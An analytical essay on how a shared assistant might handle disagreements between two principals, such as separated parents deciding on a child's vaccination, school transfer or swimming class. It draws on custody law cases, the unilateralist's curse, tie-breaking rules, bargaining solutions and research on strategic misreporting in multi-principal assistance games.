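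Who may decide depends heavily on local law. In Japan, joint custody after divorce became available on April 1, 2026, according to Metropolis Japan's *Japan Now Allows Joint Custody After Divorce*. The Ministry of Justice's *Amendment of the Rules related to Child-Rearing after Divorce* (2024) lists after-school activities and regular vaccinations as examples of decisions that one parent can make alone, depending on the circumstances. Both parents must decide together on moving the child's home and on educational choices that affect the child's future career.

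One parent could probably have Mia vaccinated in Japan without the other's agreement, while in England a judge would have to settle the same dispute. In Iowa, parents have an equal say in medical care and extracurricular activities. If a company sold an assistant with the same built-in list of major decisions in all three places, the list would be legally wrong in at least one of them.

### What each rule gets wrong

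Suppose each parent misjudges 10% of proposals, independently of the other. If either can act alone, a harmful proposal goes ahead unless both correctly reject it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so harmful proposals go ahead 19% of the time. If both must agree, a harmful proposal goes ahead only when both misjudge it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

But joint authority blocks a good proposal 19% of the time, compared with 1% under independent authority, because one mistaken objection is enough when both must agree.

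The two rules lead to different results only when the parents disagree, which happens in 18% of cases here. What matters is which mistake costs more in those cases. Let *h* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *H* the cost of carrying out a harmful one, and *G* the cost of blocking a good one. Joint authority has the lower expected cost when

*h* × *H* > (1 − *h*) × *G*

If one proposal in five is harmful, requiring both principals to agree is better when carrying out a harmful proposal does more than four times as much harm as blocking a good one. Choosing a bad day for a swimming class does about as much harm as missing the chance to choose a better one, so letting either principal decide alone works well there. With an operation, carrying out a harmful proposal could do vastly more harm than blocking a good one.

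The assistant can't tell from the parents' disagreement which of them is right. If they are equally reliable, they will disagree about the same share of good proposals as of harmful ones. So if one in five of all proposals is harmful, one in five of the disputed ones will be too.

All this assumes the mistakes are independent, but in a family they often won't be. Ana and Ben may have read the same misleading article or taken advice from the same grandmother. If *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09*r*. The table shows how often a harmful proposal goes ahead.

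| Parents' mistakes | Either can act alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (*r* = 0) | 19% | 1% |
| Partly correlated (*r* = 0.5) | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| Identical (*r* = 1) | 10% | 10% |

The two columns swap for good proposals that the rule wrongly blocks. A second approval adds less protection as the parents' mistakes become more correlated, and none if their mistakes are identical. A shared assistant could cause this correlation. If it gives both parents the same wrong summary of a vaccine's risks, they may both approve or both refuse for the same bad reason, and the record will show that they agreed. For major decisions, the assistant should therefore give both parents the original letter from the clinic or school as well as its summary.

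Hostility causes a different problem. If Ben objects to whatever Ana suggests, his objections are not evidence that her ideas are bad, yet under joint authority they block every good idea she has. The calculation applies only if both of them are trying to judge what is best for Mia.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general form of the 19% problem. Any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best overall. Each acts if they estimate that the action's value is positive. The action then happens whenever the most optimistic person approves, so it happens too often, even if the estimates are right on average.

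In their model, the action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error. If *V* is negative and *p* is the chance that one person wrongly sees it as positive, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *N* = 2 and *p* = 0.1, this gives the 19% above. With four people, which is possible when step-parents or grandparents also have parental responsibility, it gives 34%.

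The chance of a mistake also depends on how bad the proposal is. Suppose errors in judging its value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone makes a mistake about 16% of the time, and at least one of two people does so about 29% of the time. If the true value is −2, the chance for two people is below 5%. The curse mostly affects mildly bad choices, where reasonable people can easily disagree. Many disputes between separated parents are probably of this kind.

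Joint authority has the same problem in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues show that when any one person can spoil a good plan, as with the veto in the United Nations Security Council, the most pessimistic person decides. The mathematics is the same with the sign changed. They add that reversible actions suffer a milder form of the curse because people waste effort undoing each other's choices, as Ana and Ben could over the swimming class.

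One proposed remedy is for each person to be more cautious. Ana would ask what the action is probably worth, given that her opinion may be the deciding one and that Ben may have considered the same question and said no. In a version of the model where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, rather than zero. Nobody can measure the value of a school transfer this precisely, but an assistant could still encourage caution by telling Ana, before she confirms, that Ben objects and why.

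Another remedy is to defer to existing laws and institutions if everyone doing so would remove the bias. This gives some support to starting from custody and guardianship law. A majority vote, also a possible remedy, cannot settle a disagreement between two people.

The case against acting alone has limits. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it, and they accept that acting alone may historically have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, defends that view. A similar case among parents might be a mother who takes a child to the doctor although the father insists that nothing is wrong. If both parents had to agree to every medical appointment, he could stop her, which is a good reason to let either parent arrange ordinary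 checkups alone.

### A procedure for sorting decisions

An assistant could combine the legal rules and the arithmetic in four steps:

1. **Authority.** Look up the decision in the record. If a court order or the local law clearly gives it to one principal, or requires both, follow that. The other steps are for cases that the record leaves unclear.
2. **Importance.** Ask whether the decision could have a lasting effect on the dependent's health, education, home or legal status. If so, require both principals.
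3. **Reversibility.** Ask what it would take to undo the action, how long that would take, and what the dependent would go through in the meantime. If undoing it would be slow, costly or impossible, require both.
4. **Urgency.** Find out when the option disappears and what harm a delay would do. A deadline makes it more urgent to raise the disagreement, but it doesn't give one principal sole authority unless the law does.

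If a decision is minor and easy to reverse, the principal who is looking after the dependent at the time can make it alone. The assistant should tell the other principal, so that they can point out a mistake while it is still easy to fix.

When it is unclear whether one parent may decide alone and the action is hard to undo, the procedure leans toward requiring both to agree, since a wrongly delayed action can still happen later. The same caution should not apply to every decision. Japan's Ministry of Justice lists undue interference in the other parent's day-to-day care among the acts that may breach parents' duty to respect each other. If any objection from Ben made an everyday decision joint, the assistant would make such interference easy.

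The urgency step needs an exception for emergencies, and the law recognizes some deadlines too. Under the Japanese rules, one parent may act alone when there is no time for discussion or a court decision and the delay would put the child's interests at risk. The ministry's examples include emergency treatment and an approaching school admission deadline after exam results are out. If applied carelessly, this exception would reward a parent for holding back a form until the last day. An assistant that applies it should check when each parent learned of the deadline, and should raise any disagreement as soon as it sees one.

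Both parents accept that Mia takes swimming lessons, and the day is minor and easy to change, so the decision depends on who is looking after her. If she is with Ana both on Saturdays and on the new weekday, Ana can move the class and the assistant should tell Ben. If Saturdays are Ben's, the change affects his time with Mia, and the assistant should ask him first. The assistant should also check whether the Saturday class has a waiting list, because if it does, Mia may not be able to get her place back.

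Choosing a school is a joint decision in Iowa, so Ben alone can't authorize the assistant to submit the transfer form, even with a Friday deadline. The Japanese exception wouldn't clearly help him either, because Ana disputes whether Mia should transfer at all, and Japan has a separate procedure in which a family court can name one parent to decide a contested matter. The assistant should ask the school whether the form commits Mia to moving or only reserves a place. If it only reserves a place, Ana might agree to submit it.

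Vaccinating Mia is an irreversible medical decision, so in Iowa both parents must agree to it. The assistant should treat booking the appointment as part of that decision unless Ben agrees to hold a date while they talk. Either parent can cancel a booking, but once the date is in the calendar, Ana can take Mia without Ben's agreement, and the nurse may assume that both parents have agreed. The assistant should also ask the clinic whether waiting carries any particular risk, for example because of a measles outbreak at Mia's school.

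**Otto's move.** Carla and Dev must agree, assuming the court gave them both authority over where Otto lives and did not leave that choice to him. The move is important, but how reversible it is depends on what happens to his house. Otto could come home after a month unless they sell it to pay the fees, though moving twice might be hard on him. Moving Otto and selling his house are separate decisions, so the assistant should not treat an agreement to accept the room as permission to contact an estate agent.

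Some steps may require more than the agreement of both principals. Under the older text of the German code that the ministry translated, a court-appointed custodian needed the court's approval to end the lease on the adult's rented home. An assistant working for two such custodians should have asked for that approval before sending the landlord a letter, even if both had told it to go ahead.

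## Rules agreed in advance for breaking a tie

If both parents must agree and they don't, the assistant leaves the school transfer form unsent. Ana and Ben can prepare for this by adopting a tie-breaking rule, which determines either the outcome or who decides. The best time to choose one is before any dispute, when neither of them knows which side they will be on.

Majority voting can't settle a dispute between two people because the vote is always one to one. No other voting rule can always settle it either if the rule treats both parents alike and both options alike. Suppose Ben votes to submit the form and Ana votes not to. Swapping their votes must leave the result unchanged, because the rule treats the parents alike, but must also reverse it, because the rule treats the options alike. So any rule that always gives an answer has to favor one parent, favor one option, or use something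 other than the votes, such as a calendar, an expert or a coin toss.

American law on medical decisions has the same difficulty. The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, another Uniform Law Commission model statute, lets close relatives act as *surrogates* for a patient who can't decide and has no available guardian or appointed agent. Adult children share a rank, so Carla and Dev could be Otto's surrogates if no court had appointed them. Under the 1993 text, the doctor follows the majority within the rank. If the relatives divide evenly, they and everyone ranked below them lose authority over that decision. Under the 2023 revision, the doctor first seeks the views of relatives in the same rank who haven't yet spoken. If the split remains, the state's other law on patients without capacity applies. A third sibling could break the tie, but if Otto has only two children, neither version resolves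 the disagreement.

### Final say after consultation

A rule can openly favor one parent. Both parents discuss the decision, and if they can't agree, the parent named in the rule decides.

Adam and Grace Santo had two young sons when they divorced in 2011, and the trial judge found that they had been "at war with each other since 2010". The father asked for sole custody. The judge kept joint custody but gave him the final say on education, religion and medical issues, and gave the mother the final say on choosing a therapist. Maryland's highest court upheld the order in *Santo v. Santo* (Adkins, 2016). The parents must first try to decide together. The parent with the final say may use it only if they reach an impasse after deliberating in good faith, and must have weighed the other parent's ideas.

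Courts make such orders mainly because a child sometimes needs a decision by a certain date, even if the parents never agree. Adkins also gave weight to the trial judge's view that the boys needed a close relationship with both parents, which sole custody for the father would have undermined. According to *Final Decision-Making Authority in Joint Legal Custody* (2011), a post on a Mississippi legal blog, both judges in one district refused to approve joint legal custody without a tie-breaker. The post's reasoning is that there can't be "a committee of two".

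Arizona's supreme court has held that giving one parent the final say doesn't give that parent sole authority, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Nicaise v. Sundaram Case Brief* (2019). Both parents still hold authority, and one parent's view prevails only if they fail to agree. The other parent keeps the legal right to take the child to a doctor, for example, subject to consultation and the approval of the parent with the final say. The case concerned a judge's order giving a father the final say on medical, mental health, dental and therapy decisions. An appeals court had called this "in reality, an award of sole legal decision-making", taking roughly the view that consultation becomes empty when one parent knows he will win.

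The legal difference is real, but it doesn't guarantee that the parent with the final say will listen to the other. Adkins discusses *Downing v. Perry*, a 2015 case from Washington, D.C., in which a father with the final say met the mother's suggestions with a "patterned negative response". The appeals court upheld an order moving his final say to a neutral third party. In the Santo case, the father got the final say on medical issues even though the court called him "dictatorial" and the mother testified that he and a doctor had changed a son's medication without discussing it with her.

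Whether consultation achieves anything probably depends on why the parents disagree. If Ben doesn't know that the new school has no after-school care, Ana can change his mind by telling him. If they know the same facts but want different things for Mia, Ben can listen and then do what he had planned.

Sometimes the parents can't easily consult each other. In *Rhodes-Hamby v. Askew* (2026), the Arizona Court of Appeals described a 2024 divorce decree that gave the parents joint authority and the father the final say, but kept in force an order prohibiting the mother from contacting him. An assistant that carried messages between them might help her breach the order, so it would need to know what contact the court permits.

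### Dividing decisions by subject

The parents can also split the subjects, so that Ana decides about health and Ben about school. Voss (2026), in *Every Family for Themselves*, counted 29 US states whose statutes expressly let courts divide decision-making rights in this way. A court can give one parent authority over something as narrow as COVID-19 vaccination or as broad as all medical care. The count understates how common the practice is because it covers only statutes. Courts in Maryland and North Carolina, which are not among the 29, have also approved such divisions.

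Iowa isn't among them either, and its courts mostly refuse to break ties between joint custodians. Ana and Ben could still divide the subjects privately there. The assistant would then know what they want it to do, but their legal authority over Mia wouldn't change.

Dividing decisions by subject lets each parent decide where they know most or do most of the work. The Mississippi post describes parents of a paraplegic child who gave the father the final say, although the child lived with the mother, because he drove the child to school and to frequent medical appointments in another city. Dividing decisions this way also reduces arguments, since most decisions are assigned to one parent before anyone disagrees.

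Dividing decisions by subject works badly where the subjects overlap. A parent who is losing an argument about health can describe it as an argument about school, and medication that a child takes in class is arguably both. Dividing them by financial impact is even worse, because almost every important decision about a child costs money. UNC School of Government's *Should Little Johnny Play Football or Take Piano Lessons?* describes a North Carolina order that let the mother make most decisions but gave the father any decision with a significant financial impact on him, so he could have claimed a great many decisions. An appeals court reversed the order because the judge's findings didn't support it.

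The same state's courts have also considered how broad one parent's final say should be. In *Eddington v. Lamb* (Elmore, 2018), the parents of a boy with ADHD disagreed about his medication, and the father had enrolled him in after-school care without asking the mother. The trial judge gave the mother the final say on all health care and education. The appeals court vacated that part of the order. The evidence might have justified giving her the final say on ADHD treatment and after-school enrollment, but the parents had no other health dispute on record, and their disagreement over after-school care was little evidence of who should choose a school.

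A court can uphold a broad grant of authority if the findings support it. Young (2020), in *Ward v. Halprin*, upheld a mother's final say on all major issues. But a narrow grant is easier for an assistant to apply, because "Ben decides which school Mia attends" leaves less to interpret than "Ben decides about education". The Mississippi post offers a sample clause that lets a father choose the child's school within one county while both parents live there, and leaves every other decision to the mother, so no decision is unassigned.

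The post also rejects letting whichever parent has the child at the time decide. This works for bedtimes and swimming days, but the effects of a vaccination or a change of school carry over into the other parent's time.

### Turns, experts and chance

With **alternating turns**, Ana breaks the first tie, Ben the second, and so on. Nobody has to judge who is right, and over the years each parent decides about half the ties.

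Parents can easily game a rule that they take turns breaking ties. If the turn passes after every tie, Ben can start a dispute about a haircut when it is Ana's turn, let her win, and then raise the school transfer when it is his. If Ana instead decides in odd years and Ben in even ones, he can stall until his year begins. Separate turns for major and minor decisions would prevent the first tactic but not the stalling. Mia could also end up changing schools one year and changing back the next, so a decision should stand for a minimum period regardless of whose turn it is.

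The parents can agree to follow the written advice of **a named expert** they both trust, such as Mia's pediatrician on vaccines. Only this rule brings in new knowledge about what would be good for Mia. However, whoever chooses the expert may in effect choose the answer, since most pediatricians' advice on routine vaccines is easy to predict. Ben might also accept the rule before a dispute and refuse it afterwards.

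Parents can also control what the expert hears, or misreport what the expert said. In the Eddington case, the father testified that "a doctor" had told him melatonin caused his son's nosebleeds, and the trial judge didn't find this credible. In the Santo case, a psychiatrist had the impression that the mother no longer wanted to communicate, and relied on the information he could still get. So the assistant should send the expert a question that both parents have approved, attach both parents' accounts, and send them the reply at the same time. The expert must also agree to the role, since many doctors will advise parents but won't settle disagreements between them.

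**Chance.** A coin toss is free, gives each parent an equal chance, and leaves no decision-maker for them to lobby. It may be the best rule available for the swimming class, because either day would suit Mia well enough and an argument would be worse than picking the wrong day.

A coin toss is a poor way to settle anything serious because the result doesn't depend on the evidence. If one school would be clearly worse for Mia, she would still have a 50% chance of going there. A coin toss also gives each parent a reason to propose things the other will refuse, because any proposal has a 50% chance of getting through. If Ben can bring the same idea back twice after losing, his chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The rule therefore needs to ban repeats, and the parents need a toss that both can check, such as the last digit of an official lottery number drawn after they have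 agreed on the question.

### Scores and bargaining

Researchers who study machines with several principals often start from numerical scores instead, and the usual choice is a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a theorem by Harsanyi that supports this choice. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no change would make one principal better off without making the other worse off. If the principals agree on how likely each outcome is, such a policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

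Ana and Ben may both want Mia to get help with reading but disagree about how likely the new school's reading program is to be running in September. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 90% chance and Ana thinks there is a 30% chance. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are not enough in such cases, and that the weights should shift toward the person whose expectations better fit what happens. If the parents start with equal weights and the program runs, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.3, so Ben's preferences count three times as much as Ana's. Both could accept this rule in advance because each expects to be right.

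This rule would be alarming in a family, because a parent could lose most of her influence through one bad forecast even though the custody order makes her an equal. But it suggests a sensible kind of agreement. Ana and Ben could agree that Mia will transfer if the program has a teacher by August 1 and stay otherwise. Because they disagree about whether it will, each would expect to get the outcome they want.

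Bargaining theory avoids setting weights. The Nash bargaining solution, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out, picks the possible agreement that makes

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

as large as possible. Here u_A is what the agreement is worth to Ana, and d_A is what she gets if there is no agreement. It is the only solution that wastes nothing, treats the parties symmetrically, ignores the scale of each person's scores, and doesn't change when someone removes an option that it wouldn't have picked. Because the scale doesn't matter, Ana gains nothing by doubling all her numbers.

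The difficulty is the fallback values, d_A and d_B, which together form the *disagreement point*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers have to specify this point but usually leave it implicit. It can determine the result of a custody dispute. Suppose each parent scores 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and they may agree to toss a weighted coin, so their expected scores add up to 1.

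- If the fallback is that the form goes unsent, Ana already has 1. No agreement can improve on that for her, so the form stays unsent.
- If the fallback is a court case, it might be worth 0.5 to Ana, who can afford a lawyer, and 0.1 to Ben, who can't. That leaves 0.4 to share. The product is largest when each gains 0.2, giving Ana 0.7 and Ben 0.3, which means a coin weighted 70 to 30 in Ana's favor.

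So the parent with more money has better odds of choosing the child's school. A parent who fears losing is at a similar disadvantage. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which two agents divide a pie and one of them is averse to risk. The Nash solution gives that agent a third of the pie. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain, raises the share to 38%. Both calculations leave out Mia, as the weighted sum does.

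### When it pays to exaggerate

These methods also need honest scores. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that tries to learn the goals of several people and then act for all of them. Each person wants the machine to follow their own preferences, so each may have a reason to mislead it.

Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a rule doesn't use chance and never gives anyone a reason to misrepresent their preferences, then either it allows only two possible outcomes or one person makes the choice. A rule that may use chance but still gives no one such a reason has to be a lottery over rules of roughly those two kinds.

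In a simulation of this problem, two people each showed a robot a route across a small grid. The robot combined the routes to infer what the people valued, then planned its own. When the two people's tastes overlapped, the second person did best by showing an honest route. When the first person cared only about something the second had no interest in, the second did better with a misleading route, in effect exaggerating how much they liked or disliked something. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), showed that a computer can find such misleading routes quickly.

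For Ana and Ben, this is another reason not to let the assistant weigh how strongly each of them feels. The decision whether to submit the form has only two outcomes, so a fixed rule that takes only a yes or a no from each parent gives neither a reason to lie about their preference. With three or more schools to choose from, giving one parent the final say still gives neither a reason to lie, because only that parent's choice counts. The same is true of tossing a coin to pick which parent decides.

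The protection is limited. Parents can still lie about facts, and if there are three possible schools, Ben could present the choice as "transfer or stay" and leave out the school Ana likes best. Taking turns stops providing the protection once the parents think about more than one dispute, because today's tie affects who decides the next one.

People also have less reason to mislead the machine when their own actions have consequences for them. In the follow-up paper, β is how much a person cares about the direct results of their own actions compared with the results of the machine's. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than *M* and β is greater than *M*, nobody gains by misleading the machine, whatever method it uses to combine preferences. Raising β helps even below that level. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that a voter could gain by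 misrepresenting falls from a third to a ninth when β rises from 0 to 1.

A parent who says Saturday swimming matters and drives Mia there every week has given better evidence than one who only writes about it. But driving is easier for a parent with a car and free Saturdays, so an assistant that relied on such evidence would favor the parent with more time and money.

Later work has mostly looked for weaker guarantees than *strategyproofness*, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which concerns training AI models on the preferences of different groups, treats strict strategyproofness as usually too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain. *The Alignment Game* (2025) is an exception, because in its two-party model neither party can gain by misreporting, whatever the other reports. That result depends on a process in which both parties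 repeatedly filter a model's outputs, so it wouldn't carry over to an assistant that reads two parents' messages and decides whom to believe.

### A set-up form for Ana and Ben

The form below uses different rules for different decisions. Suppose Ana and Ben live in a state that allows such rules, and a court has added these rules to their custody order.

| Decision | If they can't agree | Limits |
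|---|---|---|
| Day and time of existing activities | Coin toss | Same question not again for six months; no changes to the other parent's time |
| Which school Mia attends | Ben decides after consultation | Doesn't cover counseling, special education or fees above an agreed sum |
| Choice of doctor and dentist | Ana decides after consultation | No change of doctor during a vaccination dispute |
| Routine vaccinations | Written advice of Mia's current pediatrician | Both approve the question and receive the reply together |
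| Everything else | No tie-breaker | Both must agree |

The limit on changing doctors is meant to keep Ana from deciding the vaccine question by choosing a new pediatrician. Either parent may ask to renegotiate the form at any time, but the old terms apply to a dispute that has already begun. A new court order overrides the form immediately.

Before Ben can use his final say on the school, the assistant checks three things:

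1. Both parents have had the school's letter and the blank form for at least seven days.
2. Ana has given her reasons in writing, or has let two reminders pass without replying. Silence doesn't count as agreement, but it can't block the decision forever.
3. Ben has answered each of her reasons in his own words.

The form requires a written exchange because the assistant can't check what was said on a phone call if the parents remember it differently. The assistant also shouldn't draft Ben's answers. It could write a thoughtful reply to every objection in seconds, and the record would then suggest that Ben had consulted carefully even if he hadn't read any of the objections.

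In the case of the transfer form, the school's letter arrived three weeks before the deadline, and the assistant sent it to both parents that day. Ana objects that the bus ride takes 50 minutes and that Mia would lose her two closest friends. On Wednesday, Ben replies that he has thought about it and wants the form sent. The assistant tells him that he hasn't answered either objection. On Thursday evening, he writes that he will drive Mia on his days, that the bus ride is a fair objection on Ana's days, and that the friends live on his street and can still visit. Ana is unconvinced. The assistant doesn't judge whether Ben's answer is good, because the rule leaves that to Ben. It tells both parents that it will submit the form at noon on Friday, so Ana has the morning to point out a missed step or call a lawyer.

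These checks can show only that Ben replied to Ana, not whether he took her seriously. A longer record is more informative. If he has overruled her in ten disputes out of ten without changing a detail, his conduct resembles the father's in *Downing v. Perry*, and either parent can take that record to a court. The assistant shouldn't remove his final say on its own initiative.

If Ben had held the letter back until Thursday, the first check would fail and he couldn't use his final say by Friday. The assistant would ask the school for more time and wouldn't send the form unless Ana agreed. It should do the same in Iowa if the parents had only a private agreement and Ana withdrew from it before the deadline, because the law there still gives her an equal say.

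When the assistant submits the form, it should state that Ben made the decision under the custody order and that Ana objects. If the form has a signature line for each parent, the assistant must leave Ana's blank.

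## Waiting: what happens when the assistant carries out neither instruction

Ana and Ben's set-up form has no tie-breaker for most subjects, and many parents will never fill in such a form. When parents disagree about something that needs both to agree, the assistant can abstain, which leaves things as they are.

### The case for doing nothing

The assistant knows Ana and Ben mainly through their messages, so it has little basis for judging which of them is right about a vaccine. If it waits, it doesn't have to judge, and neither parent gains by writing last or more forcefully. Waiting also fits the custody order, because acting on Ana's word alone would treat Ben as having less authority than she does.

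An assistant that waits avoids acts that nobody can undo, and people can usually correct the mistakes it makes by waiting. If it doesn't book a vaccination appointment that Mia should have had, Ana can probably get another one next week.

Waiting may also push the parents to talk. If the assistant always produced an answer, Ana and Ben would have a reason to lobby it instead of persuading each other.

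All this is not enough, because waiting doesn't keep the assistant out of the dispute. In each of this week's three disputes, one parent has asked it to leave things alone. If it waits on all of them, Ben gets his way on the swimming class and the vaccination, and Ana gets hers on the school.

Waiting also favors one side in Carla and Dev's dispute, even though accepting the care home's room and declining it are both actions. If the assistant leaves the offer unanswered, the home will eventually give the room to someone else, which is the outcome Dev wants.

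### A vaccination dispute in Iowa

Judges have argued about this problem, most fully in the Iowa Supreme Court's January 2024 ruling *In re the Marriage of Mary C. Frazier and Shannon L. Frazier*.

Mary Streicher and Shannon Frazier had two young children when they divorced in 2014. Their decree gave them joint legal custody and gave Mary physical care. It required them to decide jointly on several kinds of medical treatment, and to try mediation or counseling before starting any legal action. In December 2021 they disagreed about whether to vaccinate the children against COVID-19. Mary wanted to, Shannon did not, and mediation failed.

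Mary then filed an "application for vaccination determination", asking the trial court to authorize the vaccination. She asked for nothing else, and said in her brief and at oral argument that she didn't want to change Shannon's status as joint custodian. The trial court dismissed the application because it thought it had no power to resolve the dispute.

According to the Iowa Courts page on *In re Marriage of Frazier*, an appeals court reversed the dismissal because it thought equal custody rights sometimes require a court to break a tie. The Iowa Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the dismissal.

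The majority read the right to "equal participation" in Iowa's definition of joint legal custody as indivisible. A court could not give Mary one decision while the parents shared the rest, because that would reduce Shannon's right to participate equally. A court could change who had legal custody, but only if a parent petitioned for this and proved that circumstances had changed substantially. The majority also found that the decree did not clearly reserve future disputes for a judge.

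This left Mary to persuade Shannon, or to seek sole legal custody and, if she won, decide alone. The majority accepted that its reading "tends to favor the status quo", since nothing changes until the parents agree or modify the custody order. It added that years of litigation over one vaccine might well suggest that joint custody no longer suited this family.

### The status-quo veto

Justice McDonald dissented. He argued that when parents disagree over two options, one parent always prevails. Either a judge decides on evidence about the children's interests, or one parent wins through "a status-quo veto", as Shannon could simply by refusing. If a ruling for Mary would have diminished Shannon's right to equal participation, McDonald could not see why Shannon's refusal didn't diminish Mary's. He thought a hearing would have kept the parents equal, because both could present evidence and arguments.

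He also thought the ruling would make small disputes expensive. A parent who wants a court to decide about one vaccine must now petition to change legal custody, which involves a filing fee, mandatory exchange of evidence, classes and mediation. Each parent also risks losing their say on every subject. McDonald reported that at least one party has no lawyer in 70% of Iowa divorce cases, and neither has one in 33%.

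The majority agreed that a court able to decide such a dispute should look to the child's best interests. But it held that Iowa's statute gave courts no such power, and that improving the statute was the legislature's job. It also worried that under McDonald's approach, parents could go to court over football or pink hair dye, and the one with more time and money would have the advantage. It quoted older cases, including a 1985 Colorado ruling that called the court "a stranger to both child and parents".

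McDonald is right on the narrow point, and the majority came close to conceding it. None of the majority's reasons shows that refusing to decide treated Mary and Shannon alike. The rule also seems unlikely to even out over many disputes in a family like theirs, because each parent would have to be the one who wants a change about half the time. The parent who has the children most of the week deals with the doctors and teachers and will probably propose more of the changes, so a rule that favors leaving things alone will tend to favor the other parent.

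The majority's arguments about authority are better. A judge may lack the power to settle a dispute even if refusing to settle it helps one side. McDonald answered that Iowa's trial courts are courts of equity, with a broad inherent power to protect children. Voss compares Iowa with Michigan, where the law also prevents courts from dividing joint custody by subject. In *Lombardo v. Lombardo* (1993), which the Iowa majority never discussed, Michigan's appeals court still held that when joint custodians can't agree on an important matter, the court has a duty to decide it. So equal rights between parents don't prevent a court from breaking a tie.

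An assistant can't use McDonald's answer, because nobody has given it a court's powers over children. The objections to letting a stranger decide apply more strongly to software than to a judge who has heard both parents under oath. So the assistant isn't entitled to side with Ben just because waiting favors Ana. But it shouldn't tell Ana and Ben that waiting is neutral, and it should care how long the wait lasts.

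The majority's worry about volume also applies to assistants. The expense of going to court keeps most disagreements about things like hair dye from reaching a judge, but a parent could raise a new objection with an assistant every evening for free. If each objection froze the matter in dispute, the parent who objected most would have an advantage. This is another reason to let one parent handle everyday decisions.

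### What happened in Iowa afterwards

Sole custody is hard to get because, as Voss explains, a parent must show by clear and convincing evidence that joint custody is unreasonable and against the child's interests. In one earlier case, the mother did not get sole custody even though the parents slammed car doors when they handed over the children and disagreed about medical treatment and activities. In another, an appeals court found that different views on vaccination and education were not enough to justify sole custody. Parents who cooperate reasonably well but are stuck on one question may therefore have no remedy.

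Some have tried anyway. Voss cites Judge David Cox, who said at a 2024 training session that he was seeing more requests for sole custody and thought the Frazier ruling was the reason. Jake Koller, who represented Mary, was advising clients to ask for sole custody but warning them that it would be difficult, slow and expensive. Another lawyer described a trial at which the judge warned that the court might award sole custody even though neither parent had asked for it. These are a few professionals' impressions, and they don't show how many families the ruling has affected or how their children have fared.

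The reports do fit the incentives. Voss points out that Shannon had no reason to collaborate, because the outcome he wanted was already in effect. This weakens the argument that waiting makes people talk. Waiting puts pressure on both parents only when both dislike the present situation. Otherwise one can do nothing while the other has a reason to escalate, which with a shared assistant might mean trying to remove the first parent from the account.

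In *Venechuk v. Landherr* (2025), the Iowa Supreme Court narrowed the ruling. A mother wanted to move her daughter to another school district. The parents' 2018 decree named the girl's school district and required court approval for a change if they disagreed. The court held that a judge could rule on the mother's request without anyone seeking sole custody, because she was asking to modify a term of the decree. Mary had asked what the court called a "free floating" question, because her decree had no term on the subject to modify.

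So a sentence in an old order can determine whether a judge can settle a dispute. If Ana and Ben's decree names Mia's school, Ben can ask a court to change it. If the decree doesn't mention vaccines, Ana is in Mary's position. An assistant that stores the decree should record which subjects it covers, because that affects whether waiting is likely to lead to a decision.

Iowa legislators tried to go further with *Senate File 523*, which would have required courts to resolve disputes between joint custodians "expeditiously" when a parent applied, and allowed courts to divide custody rights between the parents. The Senate passed it 48 to 0 in March 2025, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The House didn't pass it that year, and a House subcommittee tabled it in March 2026. The session ended on May 3, according to the League of Women Voters of Iowa's *2026 End of Session Review* (2026), and the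 bill had gone no further.

A different bill, Iowa's *House File 2619*, did become law. It lets parents send custody disputes, including those about legal custody, to a private arbitrator. BillTrack50's *IA HF2619* (2026) shows that the governor signed it on April 16, 2026, and that it took effect on July 1. A promise to arbitrate future custody disputes binds the parents only if both confirm it after the dispute arises, or if a court approved the agreement during a family law case. If no court approved it, the parent who benefits from waiting can refuse to confirm it.

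The act also requires arbitrators to apply Iowa law, under which a court can't answer a question like Mary's. It's not obvious whether an arbitrator can, and the act doesn't address this directly.

### How a Colorado magistrate broke the tie

Less than a month after the Frazier ruling, the Colorado Court of Appeals decided almost the same dispute the opposite way in *People in Interest of E.E.L-T* (2024). Robert Larkin and Lydia Toupin had shared medical decisions about their child since 2015. He wanted the seven-year-old to have the COVID-19 vaccine, and she didn't. He asked the court for sole authority over medical decisions, authority over this vaccine only, or an order that the child receive it.

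A magistrate heard from two doctors who had seen no serious reactions to the vaccine in their own practice and from the mother's expert, who thought its risks for children outweighed its benefits. She wrote that all of them had made reasonable arguments, but treated the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which recommended the vaccine, as the authority. She ruled that the child could have the vaccine and later boosters, and left the parents with joint authority over all major decisions.

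The mother argued on appeal that a court could break a tie only if the child was in danger. The Colorado Court of Appeals rejected this because such a requirement would give a veto to whichever parent preferred the status quo, without anyone considering the child's best interests. This is McDonald's argument, and in Colorado it applies to more than vaccines. In *Marriage of Ziebinski* (2024), a case before the same court, a magistrate had chosen between two schools for parents who shared educational decisions and couldn't agree.

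Under the Colorado order, the parents were also to choose the type of vaccine together, and if they couldn't agree, the child could have Pfizer's. Without that provision, a parent who had lost the dispute over vaccination could have started another over the brand.

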